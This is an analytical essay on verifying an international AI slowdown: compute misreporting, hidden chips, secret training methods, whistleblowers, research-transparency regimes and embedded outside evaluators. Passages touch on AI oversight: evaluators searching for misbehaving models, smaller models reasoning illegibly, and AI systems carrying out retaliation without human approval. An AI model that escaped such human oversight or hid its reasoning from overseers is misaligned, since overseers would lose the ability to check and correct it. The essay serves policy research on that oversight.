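A party can also leave its chips where inspectors expect them and misreport the work they do. Larsen and Dean try to solve this problem with their fortnightly disclosures. They concede that the basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a company required to slow down would have a strong incentive to game the figures. They argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error at about 6% despite that incentive. This is their own estimate for a proposed system and is not based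 on real audits.

If the 6% refers to a company's total compute, it could cover a lot of training. At a company with 100,000 H100s, it represents 6,000 chips. In 90 days at 40% utilisation, they could perform:

6,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is almost twice the threshold at which the EU's AI Act requires a notice. The error also matters more as a company slows down. In Larsen and Dean's example, work that improves capabilities takes 66% of compute without a slowdown and 20% with one. An extra six percentage points would raise the first figure by about a tenth and the second by almost a third.

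Larsen and Dean worry most about computing done outside the company's own systems and about capabilities research classified as something else. Both could distort the report without deliberate deception, because staff with a target to meet may interpret every doubtful case in the company's favour. Larsen and Dean would therefore require the company to state explicitly that it does neither. Executives could still lie, and employees could conspire without the executives' knowledge.

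Part of the error comes from the categories. Larsen and Dean count any work that helps capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety, but they acknowledge that a precise definition is hard to give. An auditor can check whether a job ran for the stated number of hours, but deciding whether an experiment on a model's reliability also made the model more capable takes some judgment, and two honest auditors might disagree.

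The 6% estimate concerns companies that could face penalties for a false report. A state that wanted to cheat could order its companies to misreport and then protect them from punishment. Verification would then depend more on recomputation and sensors than on liability, but even Kimpson and colleagues' tightest bound for a power meter left about 6% of a chip's capacity unaccounted for.

### How hidden chips and secret software combine

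Suppose that hidden chips provide a share h of the declared capacity, and that secret software makes each of them m times as productive as a declared chip. Then:

**covert capacity = h × m, as a share of the declared total**

Covert capacity matches the declared total when its software advantage, m, reaches 1/h, where h is the hidden share. A 1.5% hidden share needs a 67-fold advantage, and a 0.1% share needs a 1,000-fold one.

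The last two columns of the table show how long a secret team would take to build that advantage if it improved its software at the given rate while the declared side's software did not improve.

| Hidden share of capacity | Advantage needed to match the declared total | At 3 times a year | At 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000-fold | 6.3 years | 3.9 years |
| 1.5% | 67-fold | 3.8 years | 2.3 years |
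| 6% | 17-fold | 2.6 years | 1.6 years |
| 15% | 7-fold | 1.7 years | 1.1 years |

These times are probably too short, because the yearly rates come from a whole industry with far more chips and researchers than a secret team would have. The declared side would also keep improving unless the agreement stopped it, and the secret team gains an advantage only from methods that others lack. If both sides read the same published papers, m stays at 1.

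Other considerations favour the covert side. It does not have to match all of a party's declared chips, because many of them serve customers. If an agreement held training to 20% of declared capacity, a hidden share of 1.5% devoted entirely to training would need only a 13-fold advantage to match it. The covert side could also avoid much of the work by stealing a finished model's weights or distilling a stronger model. In *Suggestions For Further Work*, the AI Futures Project lists both as open problems for its plan.

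Gains that appear only at large scale weaken the threat from hidden chips. In the staged test described earlier, the new recipe was 5.4 times as efficient as the old one in a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and the ratio grew by a factor of 1.2 with each tenfold increase in compute. A run 67 times smaller would gain:

5.4 / 1.2^1.83 ≈ 3.9

A hidden project would have less compute and would also benefit less from the same method. Gundlach and colleagues found a much steeper relationship between compute and benefit for the Transformer, which would put a small project at a greater disadvantage. The AI Futures Project would like to encourage research on methods of this kind, because they would mainly help the legal projects. But this disadvantage offers less protection against a secret project with 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which could do very large training runs of its own.

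A party could secretly run better software on its declared chips without hiding any hardware. If it has 100,000 declared chips and can use a secret method that triples algorithmic efficiency on all of them, it gains as much effective compute as another 200,000 chips would provide. Hidden chips equal to 1.5% of the declared stock would add only 1,500, and each would need to be 133 times as productive as a declared chip without the method to provide the same gain.

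Recomputation could expose the method in a sampled run, and if the party reports the work as something else, the share of work it misreports limits how much it can train. But the party can test the method on a few chips and then keep it in reserve. Its training capacity has still risen, because it could use the method on every declared chip on the day the agreement ended.

Nobody can put a reliable upper limit on m. Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold spread in efficiency between strong developers and weak ones. A leading company's secret advantage over its closest rivals is probably much smaller most of the time, unless it has made a discovery on the scale of the Transformer.

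### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

People can reveal things that sensors cannot detect, including what a company knows but has not yet used. Baker and colleagues treat whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence as three of their six layers of verification. All three could begin with little preparation and no new technology. It is unclear how well they would work, because that depends on how many people take part in a violation, how loyal those people are and how well they lie.

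Insiders have exposed serious wrongdoing when the law rewarded and protected them. Wasil and colleagues cite a US Securities and Exchange Commission programme that pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information. In 2016, three whistleblowers revealed that the investment bank Merrill Lynch had misused up to $58 billion a day of its customers' money. The bank paid $415 million to settle, and the three received $83 million. An employee of a secret state project would have no such protection at home. A determined government might also stop staff from contacting a verifier, so Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors meet employees regularly in person.

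The number of insiders makes a large difference. If each of n people has an independent probability p of informing the verifier in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is:

**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

If each insider has a 0.1% chance of exposing a project in a given year, a building project known to 2,000 people has an 86% chance of exposure within a year. A research team of eight has a 0.8% chance, rising to about 8% over ten years. These figures assume that insiders act independently, which real insiders do not. A government would also choose the most trusted people and tell each of them as little as possible. This would make both projects less likely to be exposed, but eight loyal researchers are easier to find than 2,000 loyal builders, electricians and suppliers.

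Tips about hidden hardware are easier to check than tips about hidden software. An electrician who knows nothing about AI can report the address of an unusually large power connection, and inspectors can visit it. A researcher with a tip about software has to explain an idea. The verifier can test the idea by training a model with it, but a successful test shows only that the method works, and the declaring party can deny having known about it. The team may also have left little evidence, because a person can remember a good idea without keeping a file. A project with thousands of chips leaves more evidence because it needs orders, deliveries and maintenance for as long as it runs.

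Interviews have a similar limitation. An inspector can ask employees where they worked last year and compare their answers, but asking whether they know a better training method amounts to asking for the company's most valuable secret, which even an honest employee would refuse to reveal. Baker and colleagues recommend keeping whistleblower programmes narrow in scope and out of public view, though any narrow version of this question would still ask employees to reveal that secret.

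Reliable lie detection would help, since an inspector could ask whether any undeclared method existed without hearing how it worked, but lie detectors do not yet work well enough for a verifier to rely on them. The AI Futures Project wants researchers to speed up work on them, preferably in the open so that no single company or government controls the technology. Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse it.

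Intelligence agencies may know much more than the public. Buckley and Barnes report in *China's spies set sights on AI semiconductors years before Nvidia scandal* that China's Ministry of State Security has for at least two years run a campaign to acquire advanced chips, partly by helping companies smuggle them. Their sources are serving and former officials from governments outside China, so some foreign agencies had learned of the campaign before the public did. The officials spoke anonymously, and China has called related espionage allegations "pure fabrication".

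A government that revealed how it knew about a hidden data hall could lose its source, but other states might not believe an accusation without seeing the evidence. Baker and colleagues note that third parties find intelligence harder to check than the other layers of verification. Intelligence is most useful for directing inspectors to a site, because what they find there can serve as evidence without it.

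### Whether detection would come in time

Wasil and colleagues define early detection as detection before a state gains any meaningful unauthorised advantage. How early that must be depends on how fast the hidden project can work. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that with ten times less compute, AI systems would take about six times as long to accelerate their own development, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8. If the same relationship held for larger reductions, a project with 67 times less compute than the full set of chips would progress about 26 times more slowly, with a range from 10 to 45.

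This is a long extrapolation from an uncertain estimate, but it is consistent with Astral Codex Ten's report that a project with 1.5% of the compute would need a decade or more to gain a decisive advantage. According to the AI Futures Project, most of the uncertainty comes from the current rate of software progress.

The longer a concealed project takes, the more chances the verifier has to find it. If the verifier has a 10% chance of finding the project each year, it has a 65% chance of finding it within ten years but only a 19% chance within two. A stolen model or a major software discovery could increase the project's capacity and also shorten the time it needs, so that a search that would have been adequate no longer is.

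Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that Plan A's authors estimate about a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or suffer serious damage within ten years. He objects that the scenario simply assumes the political change the plan depends on. If the agreement collapsed in year six, a hidden project that needed ten years would be unfinished, but its owner would enter the new race with undeclared chips and perhaps undeclared methods.

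The collapse would also release capacity that everyone knew about. In criticism included in the AI Futures Project's follow-up post, Tom Davidson warns that Plan A would accumulate "dry tinder", compute that the rules keep away from capabilities research but that a party could quickly redirect. Monitors might notice the change within days, but rival governments would still have little time to respond.

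Auditors have less time to detect misreported work than a hidden building project. The 6,000 chips within Larsen and Dean's error margin could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 48 days. A company would publish three fortnightly disclosures in that period, so an auditor who checked them promptly could still intervene. An annual audit would come long after the run had finished.

In smuggling cases, investigators often reconstruct events only later. Epoch AI notes that catching a repeat offender can reveal earlier shipments, which makes detection easier than interception. It also mentions a long gap between the US government's hold on shipments to one suspicious buyer and the indictment that made the case public. Late evidence helps a verifier correct its count of chips, but by then the chips may have been running for years.

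The verifier may never detect a secret software improvement, and the advantage ends only when others find the same method or a better one. If everyone else improves by a factor of r each year and the party makes no further secret gains, a lead by a factor of m lasts ln(m) / ln(r) years. A threefold lead lasts one year when others improve threefold a year. If an agreement slowed their progress to 1.5 times a year, the same lead would last about two years and eight months.

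## Ways to bring software research under verification

A verifier may never detect a secret training method after the fact, so several proposals would open up or restrict the research that produces such methods. The strictest would ban much of it. Most of the others are difficult because anyone who sees enough of a method to check it can usually copy it.

### Why proof exposes secrets

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have a general explanation for why arms control is so rare, which War on the Rocks applies to AI. A state needs enough access to judge whether its rival is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses to exploit in a later crisis or war. The two states can agree only if some level of access is enough for the inspecting state and tolerable to its host. Agreement is hardest when a state cannot see enough from outside and its inspectors would have to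 enter places where banned and permitted work happen side by side.

Vaynman and Volpe's two factors, recognisability and integration into civilian industry, help explain where this happens. Inspectors can check missile silos largely by satellite, but talks on an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention failed partly over commercial confidentiality. An AI cluster may serve customers, intelligence analysts and the military. An inspector who checks one training run there could also learn how quickly the state can mobilise its computing power.

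Training methods are easier for a rival to take than clusters. A rival that learns a training method can use it on chips it already owns, whereas it would still have to build a missile after learning how one works. Researchers can also memorise a method and take it with them when they leave.

### Four regimes for research

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project described four possible regimes for research under a deal like the one in its Plan A scenario. In the first three, companies would develop new models at research data centres separate from those that serve customers, and American and Chinese auditors would check the work.

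The AI Futures Project recommends the most open regime, which it calls total research transparency. Model weights, some training data and a few settings would go into a database that no human could read. Code, prompts and the AI systems' written reasoning would go into a second database, and anyone could ask for its contents. The public could also buy computing time at the research sites and experiment on the latest models, as company researchers do.

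A cap of about 1 megabyte per second on outgoing data would help to protect the weights. At that speed, a trillion 8-bit weights would take:

10¹² / 10⁶ = 1,000,000 seconds, or about 12 days

All outgoing data would also go into a public archive, where others could look for smuggled weights. A one-page description of a training method (3,000 characters) would take 3 milliseconds to send.

In the second regime, filtered transparency, researchers and chips would be inside a security boundary. Reports could leave if both governments approved them, and so could finished weights being sent to customer data centres. Researchers could also go home, and the AI Futures Project expects most leaks to happen through them.

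The third regime, algorithmic security, would stop researchers and auditors from leaving or sending information out. Each government would have to trust auditors who could tell it very little. The fourth regime would ban research that needs a lot of compute. Inspectors could enforce the ban by checking chips, without seeing anyone's code.

| Regime | Who sees new methods | Share of algorithmic advances that would leak | Covert project's gain if legal projects gain 10-fold |
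|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Everyone | About 67% | 4.7-fold |
| Filtered access | Researchers and auditors, who can leave | About 47% | 3.0-fold |
| Sealed sites | Researchers and auditors, who cannot leave | About 14% | 1.4-fold |
| Ban | Nobody, because large-scale research stops | No estimate | No estimate |

The last column assumes that the leaked shares apply on a logarithmic scale, so 67% of a tenfold gain is 10^0.67, or 4.7. The AI Futures Project calls its percentages very rough and wants security experts to improve them. The figure for publication is well below 100% because some progress comes from large datasets, which would partly stay in-house. If Epoch AI is right that better data account for most of the recent gains, publication might leak less than estimated.

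The AI Futures Project accepts these leaks because it worries more about bad regulation than about covert projects. Officials would have to decide which methods are too dangerous to use, and without publication they would depend on advice from the companies they regulate. Publication would also make cheating harder, because cheaters could not predict what thousands of outsiders might look for in the logs. Companies would have less reason to race for better methods if competitors could see those methods immediately. The two governments would also slow the discovery of new methods to limit what covert projects could learn.

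The AI Futures Project expects leading companies and much of the US executive branch to oppose publication, and fears that it would lead researchers to avoid safety studies that might embarrass their employers.

Publication would make secret methods much less useful to companies, because a company could not use one at a research site without revealing it. But a government preparing for the agreement to collapse could still test a method on a few chips elsewhere and keep it in reserve. About half of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue needed no more than a few chips.

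### The case for a ban

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The treaty would also restrict research that would make compliance harder to verify or that leads towards superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task. The restricted research includes work on more efficient training algorithms.

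The compute limit would leave a wide margin for error. At 40% utilisation, a run at the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 320 H100s for 90 days. A cluster of 16 H100s, the size above which the treaty requires monitoring, would need five years. To match a current run of 10²⁶ FLOP without exceeding the limit, a secret team would need a 100-fold gain in efficiency. The whole industry would take about four years to achieve this at a threefold gain each year, and a secret team would have far fewer people and chips. The team would also benefit less from methods that work best in large runs.

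A compute limit alone would not stop software research. The original Transformer experiments used 250 times less compute than the treaty's monitoring threshold. MIRI would therefore add legal prohibitions and check compliance through several methods, including interviews and whistleblowers.

These checks could work better under a ban. Today, an inspector who asks researchers whether they know a better method is asking for a trade secret. Under a ban, researchers would have no lawful new methods to protect, so they could say whether they had done forbidden work without describing it. The compute limit would also stay effective for longer, because fewer people would be looking for better methods and nobody would be publishing them.

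Verification is still weakest against small, loyal teams, which may have no whistleblower and whose members can lie in interviews. Twenty unmonitored clusters with 16 H100s each could also work together to complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days. MIRI expects training methods to improve before any treaty takes effect, so a model trained at the limit could by then be much more capable than one trained with the same compute today.

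Under the treaty, countries would also give up benefits from better AI, the United States would lose its lead, and inspections could expose sensitive information. MIRI accepts these drawbacks because it considers even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable. It acknowledges that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty.

### Limits that fall over time

A milder approach would permit research but lower the compute limit every year to offset better methods. MIRI's draft would allow this, since the parties could change both thresholds after the agreement took effect. Nobody would have to disclose a method, because the schedule would be based on the assumption that everyone's methods improve.

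Suppose that methods improve by a factor of r each year and the limit falls by a factor of s. After n years, the effective compute of the largest permitted run will have changed by a factor of:

**(r / s)ⁿ**

If the limit falls threefold each year but methods improve sixfold, the largest permitted run will have eight times as much effective compute after three years. If methods only double each year, it will have 70% less, and the agreement will be much stricter than the parties intended.

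The schedule would also become hard to monitor. If the limit started at 10²⁴ FLOP and were cut threefold each year, it would reach 10²² after about four years. With 16-fold annual cuts, it would take 20 months. A run of 10²² FLOP needs only three H100s for 90 days, so inspectors would have to watch small laboratories as well as large data centres.

Falling compute limits would also encourage research into better training methods, which is the reason the limits have to fall. If the limits fell to a third of their previous level each year, a party that found no better methods would lose two-thirds of its permitted effective compute annually. Publishing research would reduce this problem because everyone could use the same methods, and the parties could measure public progress before each cut. The schedule would still be too generous to anyone who kept a better method secret.

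### Evaluators inside the companies

Another mild option is to place outside evaluators in AI companies. Anthropic committed to this in September 2026, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. Both companies have since begun doing so, on rather different terms.

Anthropic's first partner was the consulting firm Accenture. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay for the work but thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

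In October Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, office space and access to internal systems. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, they see roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except for customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. METR can publish without approval. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, but METR can criticise them in public. Evaluators with the lowest of three levels of access need approval to publish.

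The exception for architecture matters here because architecture is part of the training recipe. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds it because evaluators may also work for other companies. The company says it will generally try to share it when the stakes justify it. By default, then, even evaluators with the best access could not fully check a declared change in method.

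OpenAI announced a pilot in November with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Depending on the assessment, the four groups can use some of the same source code, training data and saved models as OpenAI's researchers. But they are looking for models that misbehave and safeguards that fail, and none of the announced assessments measures how efficiently OpenAI trains its models.

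Some safety researchers think OpenAI's programme falls far short of what it promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). One critic objected that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with someone not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

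Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilot and considers the partners credible, but argues that the pilot does not meet Altman's promise of employee-level access.

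Evaluators can detect faster software progress if they have enough access. In a separate project that began before the embedded programme, METR spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR attributed most of the acceleration, which counting chips would have missed, to AI's help with the research.

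METR also compared its findings with the risk report that Anthropic published in August. It concluded that the public report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Private access had therefore let an outsider correct a company's account of its progress, which is much of what a verifier would want to do.

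### Separating the compliance signal from the secret

War on the Rocks suggests reducing the conflict between assurance and secrecy by separating the compliance signal from the secret. The verifier would learn whether a party had kept to the rules, and the party could check that no other information had left its facility.

METR's work at Anthropic was a small trial of this idea. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the supporting evidence that METR had found most informative. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development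 Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the full evidence could show other developers how to go faster.

His argument is plausible, but the separation is difficult because much of the evidence that a company is finding better methods is the methods themselves. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a person familiar with past dealings between companies and evaluators similarly said that information needed to judge a model's risk can overlap with what a company considers crucial intellectual property.

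Readers of the redacted assessment have to trust METR. It accepts no payment from the companies it assesses, though they give it access and free use of their models. This arrangement may satisfy an American regulator, but Beijing is unlikely to rely on an American evaluator that Anthropic chose. If Beijing sent its own experts instead, they could learn the methods and take them home.

Sealed computers could keep the secrets hidden and would work well for checking narrow claims. They could report whether a declared run had stayed below a compute limit without releasing the code, or compare an old recipe with a new one and release only the efficiency gain. But they could not establish that a party had no better recipe, because the party would choose which recipes to put in.

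Even short answers can reveal a lot if the verifier chooses the questions freely. Twenty answers of yes or no can distinguish between about a million possibilities:

2²⁰ = 1,048,576

A verifier who asked about the number format, then the architecture, could gradually reconstruct the outline of a training recipe, so the parties would have to agree on the questions beforehand. Separating verification from disclosure in this way is unproven against a state even for compute records, and it would be harder for research.

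### Whether a software pause makes a collapse more dangerous

Even a software pause that everyone obeyed could be dangerous if it later broke down. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* develops Tom Davidson's objection about compute building up during the pause. In Plan A, software progress stops around 2030 while compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the agreement then collapsed, this compute could speed up an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems make AI research faster and faster.

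Forethought assumes that each tenfold increase in compute makes the explosion five times as fast:

- **2033:** 5² = 25 times as fast
- **2040:** 5⁴ = 625 times as fast

An explosion that would have taken a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040. These times depend heavily on the assumed factor. With the AI Futures Project's range of 3.5 to 8 for each tenfold increase, an explosion in 2033 would take between six days and a month.

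A covert project could become more dangerous by secretly using banned software methods. Under Plan A, companies publish new methods, and an international consortium decides which are too dangerous to use. Permitted methods normally give a covert project no advantage because everyone else can use them too, but banned methods do because parties that keep the agreement won't use them. A covert project could adopt all the banned methods at once.

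Plan A relies on deterrence to prevent this. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Chips would also need regular encrypted permission from the other country to keep working. If one country cheated, the other could withhold permission and destroy the data centres.

Forethought doubts that a government could detect cheating and respond within days. It worries even more that the government would choose not to respond, because both countries would lose their data centres if it did. The cheating country might already have copied its weights and methods elsewhere, in which case retaliation would not restore the balance. Forethought suggests that the parties could program very reliable AI systems to carry out the threat without human approval. This would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could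 destroy much of both countries' computing power.

Forethought leans towards the opposite plan, which would freeze hardware and let software improve slowly. If that proved unsafe, the parties could add chips later, whereas under Plan A they would have to persuade owners to scrap valuable data centres. But Forethought concedes that adding compute is probably the safer way to make AI more capable. Large models can reason in text that people can read, while an equally capable smaller model might need to reason in a form that people cannot follow. Better software would also leak to covert projects more easily than chips would.

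A hardware freeze would be easier to verify because inspectors could look for new chips, factories and construction. But all further growth in training capacity would then come from software, and the verifier would have to judge whether software was improving slowly enough. MIRI's draft avoids this problem by restricting both research and large training runs. It would track newly made chips but not stop their production, so spare compute could still build up.

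Forethought is sympathetic to Plan A overall and is unsure which approach is safer. Someone who thinks an intelligence explosion would almost certainly cause human extinction at any speed would see little added danger in a faster one. The objection is strongest if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented the explosion.

### Whether slowing AI is worth the cost

Fist and colleagues at the Institute for Progress aren't certain that the purpose of these restrictions, deliberately slowing frontier AI (which they call pacing), would do more good than harm, partly because governments might regulate badly. They therefore look for policies that would still be worthwhile if the danger proved small. Such a policy should target only work that could cause serious and irreversible harm, have few downsides if the risks are unlikely, and avoid slowing the spread of existing AI. It should also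 not put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage or create a regulator that others could misuse.

A ban on large training runs would not meet the aim of keeping burdens low, since it would stop new frontier models whether or not they were dangerous. Compulsory publication would conflict with another of their aims, extending the American lead over China. Forethought partly shares this concern, because publishing algorithms would help Chinese developers catch up and leave China stronger if the agreement broke down.

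MIRI would answer that we have to compare a policy's drawbacks with the risk of extinction, and that waiting for proof of the danger could leave too little time to act. Fist and colleagues partly agree about timing. They warn that their preferred form of pacing, which would move resources away from the riskiest research, will be impossible unless preparation starts now. They want the United States to speed up work on verification technology so that countries that distrust each other could make agreements later.

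They wrote in August that there was some evidence for automated AI research, but that its effect on the pace of progress was less clear. METR's November report reduces that uncertainty for one company, where progress has roughly doubled in speed, mostly with AI's help. The report does not address their other worry, that governments would design or enforce the restrictions badly.
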